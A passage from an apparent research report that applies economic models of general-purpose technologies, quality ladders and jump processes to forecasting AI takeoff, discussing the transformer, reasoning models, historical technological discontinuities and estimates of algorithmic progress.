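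Computers seemed to follow the same path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compare the two cases using American data. They date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information-technology era from 1971, and find that productivity tended to grow more slowly in both than at other times, with a stronger slowdown in the computer era. But two eras are a small sample, and oil prices also rose sharply twice in the 1970s.

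Part of such a slowdown may be a measurement error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a company adopting a new technology also has to train its staff and redesign its procedures, and that national accounts mostly fail to count the results as assets. Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and output falls to 90 when ten of them spend a year learning and reorganising. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity, although the company has also built something of value. When that investment raises output some years later, statisticians see no extra input to account for it, so they overstate productivity growth. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

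Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate these hidden assets from share prices. When a company buys a dollar's worth of computer equipment, its market value tends to rise by much more than a dollar. They attribute the excess to the training and reorganisation that came with the computers, or to the cost of making such changes quickly. This evidence is indirect, since a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or investors' optimism. After correcting for the hidden assets, they put US productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. They kept the 2017 figure in the version they published in 2021 and attributed it there to intangible investment related to computer hardware and software. The two figures imply that the correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth between those dates.

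The J-curve and Helpman and Trajtenberg's cycle are easy to confuse because both involve a dip followed by a rise. In the cycle, people have less to consume for a while. In the J-curve, the dip is a measurement error, and the economy may be doing fine. A takeoff model needs to distinguish the two because only a real delay slows the feedback loop.

### Where is the slump?

The evidence for a real slump is mixed. Bekar and colleagues see no clear pattern of slowdown and surge after railways, iron steamships, lasers or biotechnology. Even electricity is disputed. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found no general boost to productivity as electricity spread through manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They concluded that the theory may not be a useful way to think about growth.

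Bekar and colleagues think this goes too far, because a slump was never part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. In their account, only the early models that followed Bresnahan and Trajtenberg made a slump inevitable, and they did so through unrealistic assumptions. In those models, technologies arrive from outside the economy, one at a time, and everyone immediately recognises a new one and can foresee its value over its whole life. In reality, several are usually in use at once, at different stages, and their effects on total output often cancel out.

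Another reply is that a technology spreads one sector at a time. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, extended their model to many sectors and found a sequence of small cycles, one for each sector that adopts, followed by a "second wave" of research once all have adopted. Suppose that each of 100 equal sectors loses a fifth of its output for two years while it converts. If all convert together, total output falls by 20 percent. If they convert at an even pace over 40 years, only five are converting at any time, and total output is just 1 percent lower than it would otherwise be, a difference few economists would notice in the data.

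Adoption doesn't usually go at an even pace, though. *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (Aghion and Howitt, 1998) models it as an S-shaped curve. Few sectors try the technology at first, partly because they have no similar sector to copy, and later many try it at once. The slowdown comes then, when experiments draw the most people away from ordinary production. If 30 of the 100 sectors were converting at the same time, total output would be 6 percent lower. This version explains why a slump might appear decades after an invention, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a slump at almost any date could count as evidence for it.

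In a 2011 model, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey removed more of the early assumptions. One group of researchers develops new general-purpose technologies, a second finds applications for them, and producers use the applications. Nobody knows in advance when a technology will arrive or how good it will be. Bekar and colleagues report that in simulations of the model, the arrival of a new technology has no consistent connection with a slowdown or a surge. Effects are visible only in some circumstances, such as when several technologies arrive together or one is unusually powerful. But if no new technologies arrive, growth slows and eventually stops.

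These objections weaken the case for a slump in national output more than the case for the delay that would cause it. Factories did need decades to reorganise around electric motors, whatever happened to total output in the meantime. AI research is also much less diversified than a national economy. A handful of companies do most of the work at the frontier, nearly all with the same general approach. If they changed approach together, there would be little other research to offset the slump.

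### Components for a new AI paradigm

In AI research, the components include kernels (the low-level programs that run a network's calculations on a chip), pipelines for collecting and cleaning data, methods for keeping training stable, and chips that suit the calculations. Engineers have spent years tuning all of these for transformers. A new architecture that was better in principle could easily do worse in its first tests, because it would run on slow code with badly chosen settings.

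To put this into a takeoff model, let each approach have its own software efficiency, equal to its basic quality multiplied by a term for its components. The S that matters to the feedback loop is that of the best approach available:

S = max(S_old, S_new)

S grows more slowly while a laboratory works on the new approach, because some of its researchers are busy with work that hasn't produced gains yet. S doesn't fall, because the laboratory can keep using its old models.

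In the baseline, with r = 1, S doubles once a month. Suppose a new approach starts three doublings behind the old one, and a company assigns half its AI researchers to it. With p = 0.5, the other half make 71 percent of the usual progress on the old approach. Suppose the new approach has many easy improvements left, so it gains two doublings a month. It catches up after 2.3 months, by which time S has risen by 1.6 doublings, compared with 2.3 if everyone had stayed on the old approach. All the researchers then move to the new approach, which gains 2.8 doublings a month, and about eleven days later S reaches the level it would have had without the switch.

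In this example, a smooth curve would miss very little of the delay but would miss the faster growth that follows. The result depends on AI researchers being able to build the missing components themselves. They can write kernels and training recipes quickly, and adding more researchers increases output, but they can't do much to shorten a long training run or the years it takes to develop a new chip.

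Components can also carry over from one paradigm to the next, which the original model doesn't allow. In the numerical example above, the new technology needed 25 components to overtake an old one with 100. If a quarter of the old components had worked with it, it would have been ahead from the start. A takeoff model would therefore need to estimate how much of today's software and hardware a new approach could reuse. The amount of reuse probably matters more than how good the approach is in principle.

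A version of the J-curve could mislead anyone estimating r during such a transition. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work for a year on an unreleased architecture. Someone who compares the efficiency of the laboratory's released models with its total research effort will conclude that research has become less productive. A year later, when the new architecture replaces the old, the same calculation will make research look more productive than it is. Neither estimate would be a good guide to the long-run returns.

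### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap of about five years looks like a sowing phase. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that another new paradigm wouldn't need so long. Most of the five years went into scaling up, he says, and AI companies have already scaled up. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could soon give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. (How long the invention itself would take is a separate question, which he answers with a different argument.)

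The record supports much of this. The larger of the two translation models in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³, nearly 14,000 times as many. Companies had to raise the money, buy the chips and learn to run thousands of them together. A successor that ran on the same chips could use all of that from the start.

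The transformer is also a counterexample to the prediction that a new paradigm starts out worse. In the paper that introduced it, it translated from English to German better than any earlier system and took much less computation to train. It could do this because researchers already had graphics chips, programs for training neural networks and large collections of translated text, and because its core attention mechanism came from earlier translation systems. It also suited existing chips better than its predecessors, because during training it could process all the words of a sentence at once, while they had to go word by word.

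But scaling doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. In between, OpenAI worked out how to train such models on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In results the company published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The method was a missing component in Helpman and Trajtenberg's sense, and more chips would not have supplied it. Alexander himself lists human feedback as a landmark discovery of 2022, separate from the transformer.

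The five-year figure also depends on using ChatGPT's release as the endpoint. Alexander chose ChatGPT as the first commercially successful project based on the transformer, but Google was using a transformer to interpret search queries by 2019, and GitHub launched Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, in 2021. The transformer spread to translation, search, programming and conversation one after another, much as a technology spreads across sectors in the diffusion models. A takeoff model should count the delay until a new paradigm helps with AI research, which could be shorter or longer than the delay until it becomes a popular product.

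As a rough estimate, if scaling took four of the five years and does not need to be repeated, a similar transition would take one year of other work. Research running eight times as fast, the median speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assume at the start of full automation, would shorten that year to six or seven weeks. If scaling took only two of the five years, the remaining three would shrink to four and a half months. Either delay would fit inside a takeoff that lasts most of a year, but the longer one would take up about half of it.

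Reasoning models are a more recent case that fits Alexander's view. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. That is very quick for a change that Epoch AI credits with speeding up progress across the field. However, reasoning models are transformers with additional training, so nearly every component carried over from earlier models.

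Neural networks are a less encouraging precedent. Alexander's list of landmarks dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. For most of the 43 years between them, researchers lacked both the fast chips and the data needed to train large networks, and rival methods often did better. An approach that differs from the transformer as much as neural networks differed from those rivals might also need new kinds of chips or data. The computing power that companies have already bought would then be less useful for it.

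## Quality ladders and progress in randomly timed steps

In most models of general-purpose technologies, the next technology arrives whether or not anyone looks for it. In a quality-ladder model, researchers race to make the next advance, and the winner takes the market from the previous leader. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled growth this way in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992) and shared half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this theory.

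### A single ladder

The model has one main product, which improves in steps. If n people do research, the next innovation arrives at a hazard rate of λn, where λ is one researcher's chance of success per year (not the exponent λ in the Jones equation). With n = 50 and λ = 0.001, the hazard rate is 5 percent a year and the average wait is 20 years. Innovations follow a Poisson process, a jump process without memory, so if 19 years pass without an innovation, the expected wait is still another 20 years.

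Each innovation multiplies quality by γ. The better product costs no more to make, so the innovator drives the old leader out of the market and earns monopoly profits until somebody else makes the next innovation. The logarithm of quality rises by ln γ at each step, and an average year has λn steps, so

average growth rate = λn ln γ

With γ = 2, growth averages 3.5 percent a year, but quality stays constant for years at a time and then doubles in a single step.

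The number of researchers depends on what research pays. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, derive it from the value of an innovation. If π is the yearly profit and ρ is the interest rate, then

V = π / (ρ + λn)

The hazard rate is added to the interest rate because the profits stop when the next innovation arrives. If both rates are 5 percent, an innovation is worth ten years' profit, half of what it would be worth if the profits lasted forever.

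People move into research until its expected pay, λV, equals the wage in production. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers do research and the other 50 make the product for a monopolist whose profit equals its wage bill. The next innovation will double both quality and wages, so its owner will earn 2 × 50 = 100 times today's wage every year, which makes V 1,000 times today's yearly wage. A researcher with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making that innovation each year therefore expects to earn the production wage, and nobody gains by switching.

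This amount of research may be too small or too large for society. Innovators ignore the benefit to later researchers, who start from the improved product, but they also ignore the loss to the previous leader. Ignoring that loss can also make the steps too small, as Aghion and Howitt showed in 1992. A newcomer's profit is proportional to the full quality of its product, γ, while users gain only the improvement, γ − 1. Suppose a newcomer can aim for a step of 1.5, with a hazard rate of 1 per year, or a step of 3, with a hazard rate of 0.4. It chooses the small step, because 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 is more than 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The large step is better for users, who gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from it and only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from the small one.

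### How future research discourages present research

An innovation is worth less if people expect a lot of research after it. More researchers make the next innovation come sooner, which ends the innovator's profits earlier. They also push up wages and leave fewer people to make the product, which lowers the profits while they last.

In the extreme case, this stops growth. Suppose everyone in the example expects 94 of the 100 workers to do research after the next innovation. The next leader would have only six production workers, at high wages, so its yearly profit would be about a third as large as with 50 researchers. Its average time in the lead would fall from 20 years to less than 11. Research would then pay about a third as much as production, so nobody would do research now, and the next innovation would never come. The expectation is consistent, because 94 workers would choose research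 if they expected none after their own success. Under other assumptions about production, research alternates between high and low levels from one innovation to the next.

The trap is fragile because it requires everybody to hold the same precise belief about what will happen after an innovation that nobody has made yet. Even without that shared belief, the prospect of being overtaken can discourage research, and this could affect an AI company that has to divide its chips between research and serving customers. If the company expects a rival to overtake its next model within a month of release, that model is worth about a month's profit, and the company may earn more by using the chips to serve customers with its existing model.

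### Equal averages, different paths

Suppose that S triples in an average year. The ladder can produce this average with many small steps or a few enormous ones.

| Average number of steps | Size of each step | Chance of no progress in one year | Chance of no progress in five years | S after five years, within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 1.1 percent | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 190 to 310 |
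| 10 a year | 12 percent | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 110 to 530 |
| 1 a year | Threefold | 37 percent | 0.7 percent | 21 to 2,800 |
| 1 every five years | 243-fold | 82 percent | 37 percent | 1 to 59,000 |

S starts at 1, and smooth growth would take it to 243 in five years. If progress comes in a hundred small steps a year, S stays fairly close to that path. If it comes in randomly timed 243-fold steps, one every five years on average, there is a 37 percent chance of no step in those five years, a 37 percent chance of one, and a 26 percent chance of at least two. Someone who measured progress over a period without a step would conclude that it had stopped.

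The general rule follows from the Poisson process. Over t years, the number of steps has both a mean and a variance of λnt. Each step adds ln γ to ln S, so if g is the average growth rate,

variance of ln S = λnt (ln γ)² = g t ln γ

If the steps become smaller and more frequent while g stays the same, ln γ and the variance both shrink towards zero, and ln S approaches the straight line gt. The continuous multiplier is therefore the limit of a quality ladder with many small steps. It is a good approximation when a single step is small compared with the total progress in the period of interest, even if every step is an unpredictable discovery.

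The averages in the table are of ln S. The average of S itself is useless when steps are large, because a few extremely lucky paths dominate it. For the 243-fold steps, it is about 10¹⁰⁵ after five years. A modeller who simulates large steps should report medians and ranges.

A modeller can turn a smooth takeoff model into a quality ladder by setting the hazard rate to the smooth model's growth rate at the current S, divided by ln γ. If the hazard rate is based on the Jones equation, this also removes the scale effect, a flaw that Jones criticised in the original quality ladders. The economist Paul Segerstrom removed it in a similar way in 1998, by making each product harder to improve after every step.

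Large steps also weaken the feedback loop, since AI systems can't do better research until the better version arrives. In the baseline with fixed computing power, smooth progress takes 5.5 months to complete twelve doublings (a 4,096-fold gain) at r = 2 and 31 months at r = 0.7. If the whole gain came as one step, with a hazard rate based on the initial pace of research, the average wait would be about 13 months at r = 2 and 11 months at r = 0.7. The returns to research would hardly matter, because there would be no intermediate improvements to speed up research or use up the easy ideas. Chance would matter much more, with the wait exceeding two years about one time in seven.

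### Many ladders at once

Aghion and Howitt's economy has only one ladder, so whoever makes the latest innovation gains a monopoly over the whole economy. Grossman and Helpman found this unappealing and gave every product its own ladder in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989; journal version 1991). Entrepreneurs try to improve all the products at the same time, and some succeed while others fail. With very many products, a constant fraction improve each year, so total growth is smooth even though each product improves in sudden steps.

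AI software has many parts too, such as training data, network design and the programs that run calculations on chips. Suppose S is the geometric average of 100 components, each of which improves 243-fold about once every five years. One step raises S by only 5.6 percent, and about 20 steps occur each year. S triples in an average year, as before, but one standard deviation after five years is now a factor of 1.7 instead of 243. The record of S can therefore look smooth even if every component improves in large steps.

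This averaging works only if the steps are independent. A new architecture might make old training recipes and chip programs obsolete and better ones possible, and then many components would jump together. If all 100 components always jumped together, S would again rise 243-fold in a single step.

Grossman and Helpman's model also implies that leaders do no research unless they can do it more cheaply than outsiders. Suppose each step doubles quality. A leader one step ahead can charge twice its production cost, so half of its revenue is profit. With a second step, it could charge four times its cost and keep three quarters. The second step would therefore add a quarter of revenue to the leader's profit, while an outsider who made the same discovery would gain half. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a leader that innovates partly replaces its own profits. Taken literally,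 this would mean that the companies with the best AI models leave the next advance to others, but in practice they pursue it themselves.

### Two kinds of innovation

Later models give leaders a role in innovation by separating large advances from small ones. In *Research and Development in the Growth Process*, Aghion and Howitt (1996) distinguish fundamental knowledge, which opens up opportunities but may be useless by itself, from secondary knowledge, which realises those opportunities. They call the search for fundamental knowledge "research" and the search for secondary knowledge "development", and they study how growth and the mix of the two affect each other.

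To see why the mix matters, suppose that a fundamental discovery takes 50 researcher-years and makes possible ten refinements that take five researcher-years each. A laboratory that divides 100 researchers equally between the two makes one discovery and ten refinements a year. If it assigns 90 to refinements, they finish all ten in less than seven months and then wait more than four years for the next discovery. Measured progress is fastest at first when everyone works on refinements, so a laboratory that considers only this year's gains would assign too few researchers to discovery.

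Acemoglu and Cao (2015), in *Innovation by entrants and incumbents*, assign the two kinds of innovation to different firms. Incumbents improve their own products, while entrants attempt more radical innovations that replace the incumbents. Total growth is the sum of the two contributions. In a draft of the paper, Cao and Acemoglu (2011) point out that subsidies for entrants might reduce growth, because incumbents that expect to lose their market improve their products less. Suppose entrants replace 5 percent of products a year with versions that are 20 percent better, which adds one percentage point to growth, and incumbents' improvements add two points. A subsidy that doubles entry adds another point, but growth still falls if incumbents cut their improvements by more than half.

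In Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, incumbents can do both. Internal innovation, or exploitation, improves a product that the firm already owns. External innovation, or exploration, takes over a product from another firm, and new firms can do only this kind. An external innovation is a major advance with probability θ. Otherwise it is a follow-up to the last major advance in that product, and each further follow-up is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. The average external step is

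s = θη / (1 − (1 − θ)a)

where η is the size of a major advance and a is the factor by which follow-ups shrink.

Akcigit and Kerr fitted the model to US census and patent data on 23,927 firms that received at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They count a patent as internal if at least half of the earlier patents it cites belong to the same firm. They estimate that about 10 percent of external innovations are major advances. A major advance raises a product's quality by 11.2 percent of the economy's average quality, and each follow-up is about 7 percent smaller than the last. The average external step is 6.9 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for an internal one. After about ten follow-ups, the next external step is smaller than an internal one.

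In the estimated model, incumbents' external innovations, which are in markets new to them, account for 54.5 percent of growth, new entrants for 25.7 percent and incumbents' internal innovations for 19.8 percent. Larger firms are at a slight disadvantage in making major advances. Per product, a major advance costs a firm at the 90th percentile of size 25 percent more than a firm with one product. In the patent data, the share of highly cited patents is roughly a tenth lower for a firm with about 370 employees than for one with about 17.

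These estimates have weaknesses as a guide to paradigm shifts. Akcigit and Kerr inferred how common major advances are from the distribution of citations, assuming that larger steps attract more citations, rather than identifying the advances individually. Their examples include the transistor and the mapping of the human genome, but an average improvement of 11.2 percent is closer to a good year of product development. The fit therefore supports dividing ordinary patents into larger and smaller innovations, but provides little evidence about inventions on the scale of deep learning.

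### Leaders and challengers in AI

Radical advances in AI have come from both outsiders and incumbents. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced many in the field of the value of deep learning in 2012. The transformer came from Google, already a leading AI company, and the first widely used reasoning model came from OpenAI when it was already the leader in chatbots. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they fit Akcigit and Kerr's model, in which incumbents also explore, better than they fit Acemoglu and Cao's division of labour between incumbents and entrants.

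However, the replacement effect may weaken a firm's incentive to build a business on a new approach more than its incentive to invent one. Google earned most of its money from search ads, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have threatened that income. OpenAI had no such business to protect and released ChatGPT first. By 2023, all eight authors of the transformer paper had left Google, several of them to found companies. This case doesn't prove that the replacement effect held Google back, because Google also had other reasons for caution, such as the risk that a chatbot's false answers would hurt its reputation.

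Company culture may also matter. *Radical and Incremental Innovation* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik, 2022) found that firms "open to disruption" are more likely to pursue radical innovation and to hire younger managers and inventors. Most of the apparent effect of young managers comes from the kind of firm that hires them, and the effect of age itself is small. An AI company that wanted more radical research would probably gain little if it only hired younger managers.

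It is harder to say whether laboratories invest less in an approach that they expect to be obsolete soon. In the basic version of Akcigit and Kerr's model, incumbents do less internal research when the average external step is larger, because larger steps encourage entry and shorten the time a firm can expect to keep its product. Akcigit and Kerr derived this result from the model's equations and did not test it on firms that feared replacement. As an example from AI, suppose a refinement of the transformer costs $60 million and saves $5 million a month. The investment makes money if transformers last another two years, but loses money if something replaces them in four months.

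The effect should be strongest for investments that work with only one approach. In 2024 Etched announced a chip designed to run only transformers, which would lose most of its value if another architecture took over. Better training data would probably keep much of its value, so a laboratory has less reason to cut spending on it. A laboratory that expects to make the replacement itself would also lose less than the incumbent in a quality ladder, which loses everything.

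Close competition gives leaders a further reason to keep investing. Aghion and colleagues describe a version of the ladder in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Suppose two equally good firms compete so hard on price that neither makes any profit, while a firm one step ahead earns 50. Either firm would then gain 50 by innovating. If they competed less hard and earned 25 each, an innovation would add only 25. A firm that is behind has the opposite incentive, because catching up brings it nothing under hard competition but 25 under softer competition. Overall, innovation tends to rise with competition at first and then fall. The leading AI companies often have models of similar quality, so the desire to escape competition may outweigh the replacement effect among them, while companies further behind give up.

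During a takeoff, these incentives would affect the direction of research more than its total amount. If AI systems supply the labour, the research workforce grows with S even without hiring, but each company still decides how to divide its computing power between refining its current approach and looking for another. The smooth models leave out this choice because both kinds of research add to the same S.

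### Steps that leave the rules unchanged

The main objection to quality ladders as models of paradigm shifts is that all the steps are alike. Each innovation raises quality by a factor of γ, but the size of the next step and each researcher's chance of finding it stay the same. The basic ladder therefore allows only one of the four ways a new paradigm could enter a takeoff model, a jump in the level of S. If the transformer were one eightfold step, the next step would also be eightfold, and it would be no easier or harder to find than before the transformer. The ladder also has no ceiling and no period in which a new approach is worse than the old one. Because the Poisson process is memoryless, the chance of an innovation is the same whether the current approach is new or nearly exhausted.

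The extensions relax some of these assumptions. A modeller can easily draw the size of each step at random. Segerstrom's version makes later steps harder to find, but a breakthrough affects difficulty no differently from any other step. Akcigit and Kerr's version comes closer to representing a paradigm, because a major advance makes the steps after it larger. With their estimates, the tenth follow-up to a major advance raises quality by 5.4 percent, and the first follow-up to a new one raises it by 10.4 percent. With the same number of researchers, external innovation would therefore produce almost twice as much progress per step after the new advance. This version tracks the number of follow-ups since the last major advance, which is the second variable that the smooth models lack, so growth can slow and then recover.

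Yet the probability that the next external innovation is a major advance stays at about 10 percent, however long ago the last major advance occurred. Firms can't look harder for a new approach when the old one slows down, because external research in this model is undirected and improves a randomly chosen product. Major advances are also all the same size, and their follow-ups shrink at the same rate. A modeller could let a new paradigm change the returns to research by drawing a new size and rate at each major advance, but AI has had too few paradigms to estimate the range of these values.

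## Jump sizes and the share of progress from rare advances

The basic quality ladder fixes the size of every step in advance. If sizes vary, a takeoff model also needs an estimate of how much of total progress comes from the few largest advances. Leaving those advances out of a smooth curve makes little difference if their share is 5 percent, but if it is 70 percent, the curve mostly describes the slower progress between them.

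AI safety researchers have argued about this for years. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarises a debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve continuously and to transform the economy well before it surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change at around human level, perhaps within hours.

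### Drift, diffusion and jumps

One commenter on the published debate proposed writing both views as versions of the same equation, driven by a Lévy process. This is a random process whose changes over separate periods are independent, and whose changes over periods of equal length follow the same probability distribution. A theorem called the Lévy–Khintchine formula splits every such process into a steady drift, a diffusion and jumps. Applied to software efficiency, a simple version is

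ln S(t) = ln S(0) + μt + σW(t) + (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)

μ is the steady growth rate. W is a continuous random fluctuation, and σ sets its strength. N is the number of jumps up to time t, which arrive at random as in a quality ladder, and each J is the size of one jump. Without the last two terms, the formula is the continuous multiplier at a constant growth rate. With only the jumps, all of equal size, it is the basic quality ladder. The proposal allows μ, σ and the frequency of jumps to depend on the current S, as they all would in a takeoff model.

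People usually want to forecast the date when S crosses some threshold, such as the ability to do all AI research. A term is negligible if deleting it hardly changes the probabilities of the possible dates. In this framework, gradualists think the jumps are negligible, and catastrophists (as the debate's participants call the other side) think the diffusion is. Someone could also think that both terms matter, so that extrapolating trends works in most years and fails badly in a few.

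Jumps are much harder to estimate from history than diffusion is. Suppose that two technologies both average two doublings a year, with the same variance. The first has a drift of two doublings a year and strong diffusion. The second has a drift of one doubling a year and jumps by ten doublings at random, once a decade on average. The first technology's monthly progress typically differs from its average by about 0.9 doublings, so a few years of data show how random it is. The second has no jumps in 37 percent of decades, and its progress in those decades follows a straight line. A forecaster who extended that line would expect half the true average growth and see no reason for uncertainty.

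Longer records reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Twenty years without a jump are still compatible, at the usual 5 percent significance level, with a 15 percent chance of a jump in any given year. If exactly one jump occurred in twenty years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 percent, and a single jump provides very little information about how large the next might be.

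This also explains why the two sides disagree about evidence. Diffusions are all fairly similar, so a gradualist can learn about AI from the history of unrelated technologies. A catastrophist sees no reason to treat the history of ships or bridges as a guide to AI, because jump processes have little in common with each other.

### Citations as a measure of lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that research on innovation clearly finds most of the value in many small advances, and that computer science has so far followed the same pattern. Even so, he too expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games. Hanson replied that one large advance should change our estimate of how large advances tend to be about as little as one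 large earthquake changes our estimate for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test how lumpy a field's progress is. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. But when researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution, which is approximately lognormal (the logarithms follow a bell curve). Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to fit this distribution too, and said that a clear deviation would change his mind.

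A lognormal distribution can give rare advances a small or large share of progress, depending on its spread. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the largest 1 percent of advances contribute 9 percent of the total. At 2 they contribute 37 percent, and at 3, 75 percent. Similar citation curves would therefore suggest that AI is about as lumpy as other research, but they would not show how lumpy that is. Citations may also reflect only the rank of an advance within its field. Every field has a most-cited paper, whether its best idea was twice or a thousand times as good as the next. Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect only rank but thought this unlikely.

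### Discontinuities in other technologies

A more direct approach is to look for jumps in measured performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including bridges, explosives and chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth. If a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

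They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Fourteen were larger than 100 years and, in the researchers' judgement, clear departures from the trend. These fourteen came from ten events, including the following:

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
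| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| The Paris Gun of the First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These large, clear jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average, and 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. Even the lower figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps.

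Some of the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) involved new physics, and several involved a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they first did, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Steady improvement in range had produced a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. AI could produce a similar jump if it had to reach some minimum reliability before it could run research projects alone.

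The size of a jump also depends on the trend researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following an accelerating, hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier data on warships better. Takeoff models often predict such accelerating growth, so an advance that looks like a jump from an exponential trend might be on schedule in the model.

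Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look small in a field that moves quickly. If S triples every year, an advance worth 100 years of progress would multiply it by about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Even Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the ceiling, 11 orders of magnitude, would be only 23 years of progress. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess ratings, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. This is weak evidence against jumps that would matter in a takeoff, because even a ten-year jump would multiply S by 59,000 if S triples every year.

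### A less selective sample

Because AI Impacts searched for jumps, its results can't show how common they are. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each one after reading about its history. The list's editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He thought that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity and 13 might have had one. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had discontinuities he called big, including aviation, printing and radar. He guessed that about four of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Excluding printing, the technologies with big discontinuities took an average of 88 years to reach their first one, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that has a big discontinuity at all has a roughly 1 percent chance of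 one each year.

These are one person's quick judgements. Replying to the post, one of the AI Impacts researchers noted that they had studied eight of the 50 technologies in detail and confirmed discontinuities in three. The researcher also pointed out that Sempere's categories range from robotics to condoms, and that a broad category contains many technologies, any of which might have had a discontinuity. Sempere compared broad and narrow categories and found that 24 percent of each had big discontinuities.

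Rohin Shah, another participant in the 2021 conversations, accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance of a large jump over a technology's whole history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches the human level at 5 percent or less. A jump could come at any time in that history, and a field with so much money and talent has probably already found most of its easy breakthroughs.

Sempere guessed that AI had a 30 percent chance of a large, clear discontinuity at some point and, if one does occur, about a 2 percent chance per year. But he noted that such figures might apply only while humans do the research. If a nine-month takeoff contained fifty years' worth of research, and the chance of a jump depended on the amount of research done, the 2 percent rate would give a 64 percent chance of at least one jump. If the chance depended on calendar time instead, it would be about 1.5 percent.

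### The transformer's share of algorithmic progress

In AI, researchers can estimate how much individual inventions contributed to progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computing power needed for a given performance about sevenfold, while all algorithmic progress over nine years reduced it about 20,000-fold. Because these gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, and log 7 is about 20 percent of log 20,000. By this estimate, the transformer contributed about a fifth of the total, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

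Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the rest by experiment. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move to the transformer, produced a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold, far short of 20,000-fold.

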